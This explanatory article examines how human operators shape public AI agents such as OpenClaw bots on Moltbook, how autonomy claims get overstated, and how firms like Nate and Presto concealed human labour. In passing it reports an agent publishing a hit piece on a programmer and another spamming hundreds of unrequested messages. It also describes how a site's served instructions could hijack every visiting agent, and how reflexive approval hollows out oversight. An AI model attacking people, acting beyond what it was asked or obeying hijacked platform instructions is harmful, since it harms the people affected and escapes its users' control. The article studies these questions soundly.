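# Hidden human influence and overstated autonomy in public AI agent experiments

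## How a public agent is built and where people can influence it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so it can act as well as answer. Since late 2025, large numbers of people have run agents in public to post on forums, trade crypto tokens, play games or write code, often with their own names and personalities. Press reports and the people who run the agents tend to credit the results to the agents. Sometimes that is accurate, but at other times a person wrote the instructions, fixed the agent halfway through, picked the one output worth showing or typed the text, and readers who see only the output usually cannot tell.

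In one early example, Alex Finn, the head of an AI content company, wrote that his agent, Henry, had obtained a phone number overnight from the communications company Twilio, connected itself to ChatGPT's voice service and waited for him to wake up before calling him. NDTV reported the story and the argument among users over whether the call was a sign of general intelligence or advanced automation with permissions. Finn also posted a video, but it shows Henry opening YouTube on his computer because Finn tells it to. Finn is the source for what happened the night before. Whether the call was unprompted depends on what he had asked Henry to do earlier and which accounts the agent could already use.

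A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. The software around it, called the scaffolding, assembles a prompt from stored files and recent messages and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, such as running a command or fetching a web page, the scaffolding carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no request. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so two agents that use the same model differ only in their files, settings, tools and history, all of which a person can edit. Howard Rheingold (2026), a writer on online communities, prefers the word "bot" because "agent" implies agency.

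### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Much of the public evidence comes from one program and one website. The program, OpenClaw, is open-source agent software that people install on their own machines. A single developer, Peter Steinberger, built it (Binns, 2026, *OpenClaw and Moltbook*), and it came out in November 2025. Reports from the first weeks often use its earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, which Krebs on Security (2026) records. Steinberger later announced on his site, steipete.me, that he was joining OpenAI. A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now runs the project. Version 2.0 changed the memory, skills and automation features (InfoQ, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*), so a description of an agent from February 2026 does not always match the current software.

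Every OpenClaw agent has an operator, the person or team that sets it up, holds its accounts and can change or stop it. Before the first message, an operator following freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* needs a machine that stays on, an API key for one of Anthropic's models and a phone with WhatsApp for exchanging messages with the agent.

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum where agents are supposed to post and people are supposed to watch. It opened on 28 January 2026, according to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses over 4 million posts there from about 185,000 active agents. An OpenClaw agent joins through a skill, a text file that describes a capability. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026),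 a single request to Moltbook's server registers the agent, and a human then verifies it by email and with a post on X. That post publicly links the agent to somebody's X account.

### The path of a single post

Suppose an OpenClaw agent publishes a few lines on Moltbook about whether it is conscious, and a newspaper quotes them a week later. The wording begins with the operator's choice of model and with the persona file, a text file called SOUL.md that tells the agent who it is and how to behave. In its guide to the file, OpenClaw suggests including tone, opinions, humour, boundaries and a default level of bluntness, and adds that the file "has real weight". OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* also lists AGENTS.md for operating instructions, USER.md for the operator's preferences and IDENTITY.md for the agent's name and "vibe". The operator can edit all these files from a settings screen. The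 agent's interest in consciousness could come from the model's training or from one line in SOUL.md. Readers of the post cannot check which because, as Luo and colleagues note, the configuration files are not public. OpenClaw recommends backing them up in a private repository, so the operator may well have a dated history of the edits.

However, these files are not always written by a person. Under OpenClaw's default instructions, the agent may change its own SOUL.md but should tell the user if it does. Under the current *AGENTS.md template*, the agent should also update AGENTS.md or the relevant skill after learning a lesson. Without the edit history, an odd line in a persona file is therefore weak evidence that a person put it there.

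People can also influence an agent unintentionally, through its memory. OpenClaw keeps daily notes and a longer-term file, MEMORY.md, and the operator can correct or delete entries in either. OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md only in the main session, where the operator chats privately with the agent. Scheduled activity also runs in that session by default, so the agent can write a post that nobody asked for with yesterday's private conversation in its context.

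Luo and colleagues looked for traces of this. They matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their operators' X accounts and compared the two on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. The agents resembled their own operators more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the operators had written no public bio. Luo and colleagues read this second result as a sign that everyday use shapes an agent, beyond what the operator deliberately configures. The result fits that reading, but an operator with no bio may still have written instructions in SOUL.md, and one who typed the agent's posts by hand would produce the same resemblance. The study does establish fairly well that the posts partly reflect the particular person behind the account.

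The agent then needs a trigger. In OpenClaw this is the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals to work through a checklist. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some ways of signing in to Anthropic's models. The operator can change the interval, restrict the heartbeat to certain hours, replace its entire prompt or wake the agent manually. Under the current default prompt, the agent should send no reply if nothing needs attention, so an agent with only that prompt has no reason to visit a forum.

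Moltbook's skill directed the agent to add an entry to its own checklist, a file named HEARTBEAT.md in early 2026. The entry was an instruction to fetch a page from Moltbook's server and follow it. Platform instructions are files like this page that a site serves to visiting agents. The developer Simon Willison quoted an early version with an interval of at least four hours between checks, and Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a later one with an interval of 30 minutes. The page lists steps for checking the feed and possibly commenting or posting, and Moltbook's instructions also include encouragement such as "be the friend who shows up". Whoever controls the server can rewrite the page for every agent that fetches it, and Willison pointed out that this leaves all of them exposed if the site's owner turns dishonest or an intruder gets in. An operator can also skip the timer and tell the agent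 to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses timing to distinguish prompted from scheduled activity, because human prompting disturbs the regular rhythm that the heartbeat produces.

The model now produces text for a post and a request to send it, and the scaffolding carries out the request as a tool call. An operator can insist on approving each request. OpenClaw's current template lets the agent do whatever the user asked for without checking again, including posting, but has it ask before taking public actions the user did not request. That rule is hard to apply on Moltbook, because installing the skill might count as a request for every later post or for none of them. In May 2026, the skill directory ClawHub audited a skill of this type, found public engagement "without clear approval boundaries" and advised requiring the user's approval for posts, comments and votes (ClawHub, *Molt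 Skills*, 2026). Requiring approval makes an agent safer, but it also makes the operator an editor, since rejecting nine drafts and approving the tenth strongly influences what the agent posts.

Tool access also makes it easy to make the opposite mistake and attribute an agent's own actions to its user. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, had OpenClaw sending him a daily news digest and then gave it access to iMessage. By his account in Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts as well. Boyd chose to grant the access, but nothing in his account suggests that he asked for the messages. Attributing them to him because he granted access would be as wrong as calling a scripted post spontaneous.

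The post needs credentials to reach Moltbook. According to the copy of Moltbook's skill file that Playbooks hosts, registration returns an API key, a secret string that must accompany every later request. The registration step is an ordinary command that anyone can type into a terminal. The key identifies the account but doesn't show whether a program or a person wrote the message, so an operator who has the key can impersonate the agent. Luo and colleagues state, based on the platform's documentation and OpenClaw's design, that humans cannot directly author posts on Moltbook. The designers intended the site to work that way, but a person with the key can still write and submit a post.

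The same doubt arises outside the forum. A Cambridge philosopher reported receiving an email from a Claude agent. *Cambridge Philosopher Says Anthropic Sent Russell’s Teapot to His Inbox*, from flyingpenguin, objects that he showed no proof of where it came from, though email headers record the servers a message passed through and the software that composed it.

On Moltbook, the agent can publish directly. Elsewhere, an operator may choose which of the model's outputs to post, which is called curation. The most commonly cited example is Truth Terminal, an AI persona with an account on X. After publication, the audience (people outside the project who watch an agent) may reply to it, prompt it, pay it or share its output. Replies can influence what the agent writes next, because it may read them at its next heartbeat and they then become part of its prompt. A stranger can get a striking answer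 by asking a leading question, and people may then share the answer without the question.

An agent's post mostly circulates as a screenshot, without the thread, the posting time or the link to the operator. People share the strange posts and leave the dull ones, which makes rare outputs look typical. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* discloses this selection in its title. It also checked one agent's story and confirmed that the tweet the agent described existed. That is more checking than most screenshots get, but it doesn't establish who prompted the agent's post.

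The news report comes last. *Fortune* ran an Associated Press story, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), under a headline about agents that "start their own religion and plot to overthrow humans". Huamani notes in the first paragraph that some people appear to be posing as AI on the site. A day later, Li's paper described the viral narratives as "overwhelmingly human-driven". Huamani put the caveat in the right place, but many people see a headline without ever opening the article.

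### Disclosed and concealed influence

Human influence on an agent is not improper in itself. Somebody has to install the software, pick a model and write or accept a persona file, and OpenClaw documents these steps publicly. An operator who gives an agent a gloomy sense of humour and lets it post gloomy jokes is configuring it in the ordinary way, not deceiving anyone.

A public account of an agent is misleading when it omits or denies a human contribution that would change how a reasonable reader interprets the output. For example, an operator might write a gloomy outlook into the agent's file, then announce that the agent developed its pessimism unprompted. The same file would not be a problem without that claim. Silence is not always concealment, either. OpenClaw tells operators to keep the workspace private because it holds private notes and sometimes other people's details, and an operator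 who makes no claim about where a post came from has done little wrong.

Disclosure can also be partial. Moltbook's verification post names an operator but doesn't disclose what that operator wrote. MJ Rathbun, an agent that attacked a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code, was described in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) as having "unknown ownership" until its operator came forward. 1F916, a forum for agents, is more open. Its front page, which Rheingold quoted in August 2026, informs human visitors that "nothing at the door stops you from posting by hand". Readers therefore know that a person may have written any given post, and can discount it accordingly.

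People can shape what the public sees of an agent by these routes:

| Route | Who acts | What the person does | What readers can normally see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance instructions | Operator | Writes the persona file, rules and heartbeat prompt | The post, without the files |
| Platform instructions | Site owner | Serves a checklist that visiting agents follow | The checklist, if they look for it |
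| Memory and repair | Operator | Corrects notes, fixes tools, restarts a stuck run | Little, unless the operator publishes logs |
| Approval | Operator | Passes or blocks single actions | Only the actions that passed |
| Prompting | Operator or audience | Asks for a post or steers a reply | Public replies, but no private messages |
| Impersonation | Anyone with the key or password | Writes under the agent's name | A post that looks like any other |
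| Curation | Operator | Chooses which outputs to publish | The chosen outputs |
| Selective amplification | Audience and press | Shares and reports the unusual ones | The screenshot or headline |

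## Running unsupervised is different from choosing one's own goals

When people call an agent autonomous, they may mean that it runs unsupervised, carrying out a task without a person approving or correcting the steps. Or they may mean that it chooses its own goals, rather than just how to pursue goals someone else set. A program that posts the weather forecast every morning can run unsupervised for ten years without ever choosing a goal. Even if an operator truthfully reports that nobody touched an agent for a week, readers still don't know where the agent's goals came from.

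The distinction predates language models. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) separated executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. A delivery drone that works out its own route to an address has executive autonomy, but it would need motivational autonomy to decide for itself to make a trip.

In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe found the same split among researchers. Some treated autonomy as the degree to which an agent can achieve its goals without intervention, so an agent that depends on others has little of it. Luck and colleagues preferred to define it as the ability to generate one's own goals, which in theory an agent either has or lacks. They conceded that independence is easier to measure and is a usable approximation. The approximation fails for public agents because anyone can count the hours since the last human message,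 but a goal may come from a file that only the operator can read.

Evidence that a human helped an agent also doesn't show that a human picked its goal. Under Luck and colleagues' definition, an agent that chooses a project and then needs a person's password to continue has lost none of its autonomy.

Castelfranchi (2011) also describes autonomy as relative in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, where an agent is autonomous from somebody, in some context, with regard to some goal. A Moltbook agent can be independent of its operator all night while following a checklist from Moltbook's server.

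### Goals, subgoals and steps

Suppose an operator tells a coding agent to make a shopping site load faster. That is the final goal. The agent finds that the photographs are too large and decides to compress them, which is a subgoal, and then runs commands and edits files, which are the individual steps. The agent came up with the subgoal itself, since the operator never mentioned photographs, but compressing them only serves the goal the operator set. Castelfranchi attributes subgoals like this to planning and problem-solving, and final goals to other sources, including design, learning and other people's orders.

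Many surprising stories about agents concern the lower two layers. If Alex Finn had asked Henry to become easier to reach, getting a phone number was an inventive subgoal, and the final goal was still Finn's. The 500 messages Chris Boyd's agent sent were steps nobody requested, but they are not evidence that the agent had a final goal of its own.

A subgoal can also look purposeful without serving any purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in small grid worlds where an agent sometimes needs a key to open a door and reach its target. The agent did this reliably. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the task became simpler, yet performance fell slightly because the useless key still influenced the agent's actions. The researchers suspect an association from training, since keys usually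 mean progress in games.

Persistence is also poor evidence that an agent chose its own goals. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats goal persistence (continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles) and independent operation as separate dimensions. An agent that tries a dozen ways around an error message can look wilful while doing exactly what its operator asked.

Four examples show how the two senses of autonomy combine:

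| | Someone else sets the final goal | The agent picks the final goal |
|---|---|---|
| **No person supervises the steps** | A scheduled posting bot; a coding agent left alone for a day | An agent told to "do what you like" (disputed) |
| **A person controls or approves the steps** | A remote-controlled robot | None of the four |

The posting bot and the coding agent share a cell, though the coding agent is far more capable. The bot repeats fixed steps, while the coding agent has to find subgoals and recover from its mistakes. A person supplies both the robot's goal and its movements. The remaining cell would hold an agent that proposes its own project and then waits for permission at every step.

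### How closely people supervise agents

Most autonomy scales measure supervision. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea machines, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces a line from it through the levels of driving automation to current scales for AI agents. It adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. That paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must ask before each action has low autonomy on this scale.

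Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a page when asked. At level 2, the user and agent share the work. At level 3, the agent leads and consults the user. At level 4, it needs the user only to approve consequential actions or help when it is stuck. At level 5, it researches and writes the whole report while the user watches the logs, with an emergency off-switch as the only control. The user picked the topic at every level, so an agent can reach the top of this scale without choosing a goal.

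Level numbers mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists several scales, including one where the AI at level 2 is a consultant that acts only when a human invokes it. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant. An announcement of a "level 3 agent" therefore means little unless it names the scale.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use agents rather than how developers design them. Anthropic had its model Claude score individual tool calls from 1, meaning the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, to 10, meaning it was operating independently. Automated system checks during heartbeats averaged 8.0 and cryptocurrency trades for profit averaged 7.7. These scores were among the highest, even though a person presumably set up the checks and wanted the trades to make a profit.

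#### How long agents work unaided

People sometimes mistake doubts about whether agents choose their own goals for doubts about what agents can do. As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli et al., 2026), thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours in a simulated world with no human intervention. The runs did depend on software that restarted each session hourly and prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped.

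Everyday use is much more modest. In early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds from when the agent started work to when it stopped. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes the previous autumn to about 45 minutes in January. Anthropic contrasts this with an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human nearly five hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures the difficulty of the task rather than the time the model spends on it. Anthropic still concludes that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle. Short turns are therefore weak evidence that an agent needs constant help.

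#### When approval is only nominal

An operator can require approval for every action and then approve everything without reading it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into five tiers, from T0 to T4. A person approves every material action of a T2 agent, while a T3 agent handles the whole task within set limits and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. If the logs show that people consistently approve a T2 agent's actions by reflex, Hsu and colleagues reclassify it as T3, even if its settings still require approval. They point to long-standing research on automation, in which people who monitor a competent system become slow and disengaged.

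An approval log can show how much human review affects an agent's actions. Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at how long reviewers take, how often they edit a proposed action and how often they reject one. Suppose an operator says that a person checks all of an agent's posts, but the log shows 400 approvals, mostly within two seconds, with no edits or rejections. That agent is more independent in practice than the description suggests. A log full of rejections would show that the operator was acting as an editor. Outsiders who know only that "a human approves each post" can't tell which case they are looking at.

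The results of each measure may have an innocent explanation, though. A reviewer may reject nothing because the agent makes few mistakes, and an approval may take six hours because the reviewer was asleep. Hsu and colleagues therefore also suggest planting harmless but materially wrong proposals, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewer catches. This is the most informative check because it tests whether the reviewer would have stopped a bad action.

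People can supervise an agent closely even when they approve fewer of its actions individually. Among newer Claude Code users, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, and this rose to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool only a few times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action to watching and stepping in. That seems right, so an approval log needs to be accompanied by a log of interruptions. Anthropic also found that 73% of tool calls made through its public API appeared to have a human in the loop, but this figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed the calls.

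### What agents do when told to do what they like

An agent given an open-ended prompt instead of a task may simply fall back on the default tendencies of its model. Such a prompt seems to be the cleanest test of goal choice because the operator doesn't assign a goal, but what the agent pursues may still not be its own choice.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models three runs each under a prompt that included "You have no external task and can do what you want". The runs fell into three patterns: building projects, experimenting on the agent's own thinking, and philosophising about its own nature. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 built projects in every run, while Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophised. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and architecture rather than self-awareness. He ran the models at low temperature, which reduces randomness and may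 account for some of the consistency. But Grok 4, at temperature zero, produced a different pattern each time.

Even this prompt contained suggestions. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", and one o3 run set itself the objective of building a knowledge base "through continuous exploration". That agent later devised a variant of an ant-inspired search algorithm, which nobody had suggested, but its broad aim closely followed the operator's wording.

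In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) ran a larger test with ten models, mostly small or older ones. They placed agents among the files of imaginary public services, such as a hospital planning its ward cover, and gave them prompts such as "Do what you want." Only the agent could change the files, so it had no outside events to react to. Agents produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7% of these open-ended runs, and in 32.4% they stated that they needed an instruction. With an explicit task, 86.0% of runs produced something. The model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. The share of open-ended runs that led to a file or a self-set task ranged from zero for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, though over half of all Apertus's runs produced only boilerplate.

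Other experiments also suggest that the model shapes which goals an agent picks. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), a small model left to invent its own tasks wrote a calculator, a password generator and several checkers for perfect squares, all common exercises in training data. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with people and found that instances of the same model varied little, while people differed from one another. Saying that an agent "chose" its goal adds little if that goal can largely be predicted from the model it runs on.

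The case for calling it goal choice begins with how autonomy is defined. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines an autonomous agent as one that generates goals from motivations, which can be built in. For example, a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation normally fits tyres, but may generate a new goal of recharging when its power runs low. On this account, a tendency that comes from training is a valid source of goals, so tracing a goal back to training doesn't show that the agent failed to choose it.

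Cloos and colleagues provide the best evidence on this side, because their agents' behavior is hard to describe as a stock response to an empty prompt. The agents got no task, only the word "Begin", a body on a simulated island and some objects to move. They built towers, invented a form of bowling and tested the island's physics. All thirteen started from the same state, but their histories diverged. One drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, while another cancelled its own juggling record after finding that the catches weren't genuine. Six discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the designers hadn't known.

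But the agents also had a SOUL.md file that described them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. In the thirteen runs, the file's influence can't be separated from the model's. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a shorter system prompt, which is the right kind of comparison for separating the two.

Much of the disagreement is about how strict the standard for autonomy should be. Luck and d'Inverno's standard is loose enough that a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks off to recharge would arguably meet it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a stricter category, "free agents", for systems that pursue their own goals and interests without defined roles or explicit instruction. It finds that none exist, because people still control all AI systems and design them for human purposes.

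Castelfranchi's relative notion of autonomy is more useful for judging a public claim. The bowling agent was autonomous from its operators with regard to bowling, because nobody suggested it, but not with regard to exploring, which the file encouraged. It wasn't autonomous from its model's training in either respect. An operator could fairly write that nobody told the agent to bowl, but claiming that it had developed a love of sport would go well beyond the evidence.

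Ordinary OpenClaw agents start from much more restrictive instructions. *OpenLife* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents running over a long period, quotes a default prompt that included "You have no independent goals" and an instruction not to seek resources or power. The agents initiated little activity themselves until the researchers changed the setup. When an OpenClaw agent announces a long-term goal of its own, it makes sense to check first whether the operator, or the agent itself, has edited those instructions.

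## Hidden human operators, from the Mechanical Turk to teleoperated robots

In some machines that look autonomous, a hidden person chooses the goals and carries out the steps. The best-known example dates from 1770, when Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the court of Empress Maria Theresa in Vienna a life-sized figure in Ottoman robes that sat behind a cabinet and played chess. A skilled chess player inside the cabinet chose the moves, and the machine beat most of its challengers. Audiences came to call it the Mechanical Turk, and its owners exhibited it on and off until a fire destroyed it in 1854.

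### How the Turk hid its player

Kempelen began each show by opening the cabinet's doors and drawer to let the audience look inside. The cabinet was about three and a half feet long, two feet deep and two and a half feet high. Clockwork that reached only a third of the way back seemed to fill its left side. The hidden player sat on a sliding seat and shifted position as Kempelen opened different doors. When the seat slid, dummy machinery moved into its place, so spectators could look behind every door without seeing anyone.

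With the doors closed, the player had to follow the game from beneath the board. Each chess piece had a strong magnet in its base, which attracted a small magnet on a string below its square, so the player could see which pieces had moved. The player then moved a pointer over a second board inside the cabinet, and a linkage copied the pointer's movements to the Turk's left arm. The player worked by the light of a candle, whose smoke escaped through tubes into the turban. Other candles in the room disguised the smoke.

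Kempelen also encouraged wrong theories. He placed a small coffin-like box on the cabinet and peered into it during play, as if it controlled something. He also invited spectators to bring magnets and test whether magnetism drove the machine. Their magnets had no effect on the ones inside, so the test gave spectators good evidence against a theory that was in fact false.

The most direct exposure came in Baltimore in 1827, under a later owner, Johann Mälzel. Two boys on a nearby roof saw the player, William Schlumberger, climb out of the cabinet after he grew faint in the heat. The *Baltimore Gazette* reported the discovery on its front page, but a respected Washington newspaper dismissed the story as Mälzel's own publicity, and few people believed the boys. The first full explanation appeared in 1857, after the act had ended, when the son of the last private owner described the mechanism.

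### Researchers who simulate a machine

Researchers sometimes legitimately hide a person behind a machine. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, the participant uses what looks like a working system while an experimenter, often in another room, reads the messages and supplies some or all of the replies. The psychologist John Kelley named the method around 1980, while developing a calendar program that accepted typed English. The experimenter intervened where the program failed, and Kelley used those failures to extend the program until it worked without intervention.

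Some participants know about the experimenter, but others aren't told, because people may speak differently to a machine than to a person. Either way, the published study describes what the experimenter did, so readers don't mistake the simulation for a finished product.

A company with a hidden workforce can similarly argue that people are filling in until the software is ready. Whether that is a fair defence depends partly on what the workers do. They may label past examples to train the software, handle cases it can't settle, or do the job in its place. What the company tells customers and investors in the meantime matters even more.

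### Nate's shopping app

Nate was an app that promised to buy from any online shop with a single tap. When a user found a pair of shoes and pressed "buy", AI was supposed to choose the size, fill in the address and payment details and confirm the order. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, filed a civil suit. He denies the criminal charges, as MLex reported in *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The account below comes from the government's allegations.

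According to the SEC's complaint (2025), Saniger pitched investors an assistant "able to transact online without human intervention". He told one investor that orders took 10 seconds on average. In February 2020, another asked how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. The SEC alleges that people, many of them contractors in the Philippines, were then completing virtually every order by hand. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee confirmed to Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

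Before one investor put money in, an employee tested the app by placing an order. The purchase went through, and the employee took this as a sign that the technology worked. But a successful purchase looks the same whether software or a contractor fills in the form. The SEC also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers would complete those orders promptly. A better test would have been to order at three in the morning, from an email address that Nate didn't recognise, and time each step.

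Most of Nate's staff apparently didn't know either. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, alleges that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. According to the office, Nate had data scientists and AI technology bought from another company, but the technology could never complete purchases consistently. The office also alleges that in autumn 2021, engineers built bots to process some of the orders that people had been handling manually. These bots were simpler than the promised AI and worked only on particular websites, and Saniger had previously told investors that Nate didn't use them.

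A June 2022 article in *The Information*, a technology publication, cast doubt on Nate's AI. The company then failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023, having raised over $42 million. Most earlier cases about false AI claims settled. *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the criminal case over Nate as the first heading towards trial, with a status conference set for 5 November 2026.

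### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold restaurants a drive-through ordering system called Presto Voice and told investors that the system eliminated human order taking. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that the system did not. Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The version that Presto began installing in September 2022 used its own speech recognition to turn the customer's words into text. Workers in countries such as the Philippines and India saw the text on their screens and entered every order, because the software couldn't. The system then converted the confirmation into audio for the customer. Presto began testing a more advanced version in June 2023, and workers still entered about 70% of that version's orders for the rest of the year.

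Presto nevertheless reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, counting only interventions by restaurant staff. If staff stepped in on five of a hundred orders and workers abroad typed all hundred, the rate would be 95% by Presto's definition but zero if help from any person counted as intervention. A financial analyst who followed the company had assumed the broader definition. Presto later disclosed that, even by its own definition, the rate averaged 85% across the restaurants using its technology.

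Some executives saw the problem at the time, and in January 2023 one objected that Presto was quoting its accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". This was slightly overstated, since speech recognition produced the text that the workers read, but it was correct about order entry, the part Presto claimed to have automated.

Presto also did not disclose that, until September 2022, every unit it had installed ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto called it "our technology". Its executives knew that people supported Hi Auto's system too but did not know the details, so they had no adequate basis for claiming that the system eliminated human order taking.

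Presto corrected the record between October and December 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating. In August, its marketing had claimed that it took more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention". Gizmodo noticed that four months later the claim referred to "restaurant staff intervention" instead. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating securities law but imposed no fine, after considering the company's poor finances.

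#### What the law prohibits

Securities law prohibits misleading investors about facts that matter to them, and neither case rests on a rule against using people. Quinn Emanuel compare the two with earlier cases that weren't about AI. Theranos ran most of its blood tests on modified commercial machines while promoting its own analyser, and Nikola filmed a prototype truck that seemed to be driving under its own power but was rolling downhill. In Presto's case, the SEC relied partly on a provision that requires only negligence, so it didn't have to show that anyone meant to deceive.

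Investors have also filed more AI-related securities class actions in the United States, with seven in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, though these cover many kinds of claim besides concealed labour. The law is less useful for judging a hobbyist's agent, because a hobbyist who exaggerates its independence without selling anything may have no investors to mislead.

### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

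Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers take goods from the shelves and leave without visiting a till. Cameras and weight sensors track what each person picks up, and software compiles the receipt. In 2024, *The Information* reported that people checked a large share of the sales. Retail Insight Network quotes *The Information*'s reporter as writing that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-May 2022, against an internal target of 20 to 50. According to Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon's checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*, around 1,000 workers in India did the checking.

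Amazon (2024) disputed this in a post about its shop technology, writing that its staff label shopping data to improve the models and "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". A spokesperson separately acknowledged that workers may validate "a small minority" of visits where the software isn't certain what somebody took.

These statements may be compatible with the reported figure. A worker can review a recording without watching live, and can label a purchase for training after the customer has the receipt. If most of the 700 reviews were of that kind, Amazon could truthfully say that people determined only a few receipts. The share of reviews that could still change a customer's bill would settle the dispute, but Amazon's post doesn't give it. On the published evidence, workers trained the system and backed it up. The popular story that people in India watched shoppers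 and rang up their goods goes beyond that evidence.

The later shop closures don't show how much human checking the system needed either. Amazon announced in 2026 that it was closing its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops, including 14 Go shops by Fortune's (2026) count. It also said that Just Walk Out was running in more than 360 locations owned by other businesses. A grocery chain can fail for many reasons, and a system that needs a lot of checking can still be worth selling.

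### The disputed story about Builder.ai

People can also invent claims about hidden workers, as happened with Builder.ai, a London company that made apps for clients. When it collapsed in 2025, news sites reported that its AI assistant, Natasha, had really been 700 engineers in India. The *Financial Times* traced the claim to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record of reporting. A newsletter writer then repeated it to more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn.

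The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* rebuts a story that the newsletter had itself repeated a week earlier. Former employees said that about 15 engineers had built a working code generator, which sent requests to OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. They also said that 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers in several countries built apps for clients using the company's tools. The viral figure of 700 probably came from this workforce. Builder.ai hadn't completely hidden these developers. In a 2021 advertisement, Natasha promised that "me and my network of geeks" would build the customer's idea.

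Response time is another argument against the story. A developer might need 10 to 30 minutes to answer a request for code, and no user would mistake such a slow reply for a chatbot's. Developers under pressure to answer in three minutes would use a language model themselves, and by 2024 a company could connect the model directly to the customer instead. The former employees said that Natasha took a few minutes to generate code. A demonstration video had cut out this wait, which looks suspicious to viewers who don't know that Natasha was generating code during it.

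The rebuttal is convincing about the code generator of 2024 but weaker on the company's earlier years, before such models were available. In 2019, when the company was called Engineer.ai, *The Wall Street Journal* reported claims by current and former employees that it exaggerated its use of AI and relied on human engineers. The former employees who spoke to The Pragmatic Engineer also had a reason to defend their work, because they feared the scandal would hurt their job prospects. Still, they gave details of the software and the team, while the viral post contained no comparable details.

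The better-supported allegations against Builder.ai concern money. It reportedly cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million. Bloomberg's *‘Entrepreneur of the Year’ Brings First Big Bust to the AI Boom* (2025) describes how its founder lost his position as investors grew suspicious. Combs (2025) reported that US prosecutors had sent subpoenas to current and former staff days before the company declared insolvency. A criminal investigation does not by itself confirm the claim about the 700 engineers, because a company can inflate its sales and still have a real product.

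### Robots with remote operators

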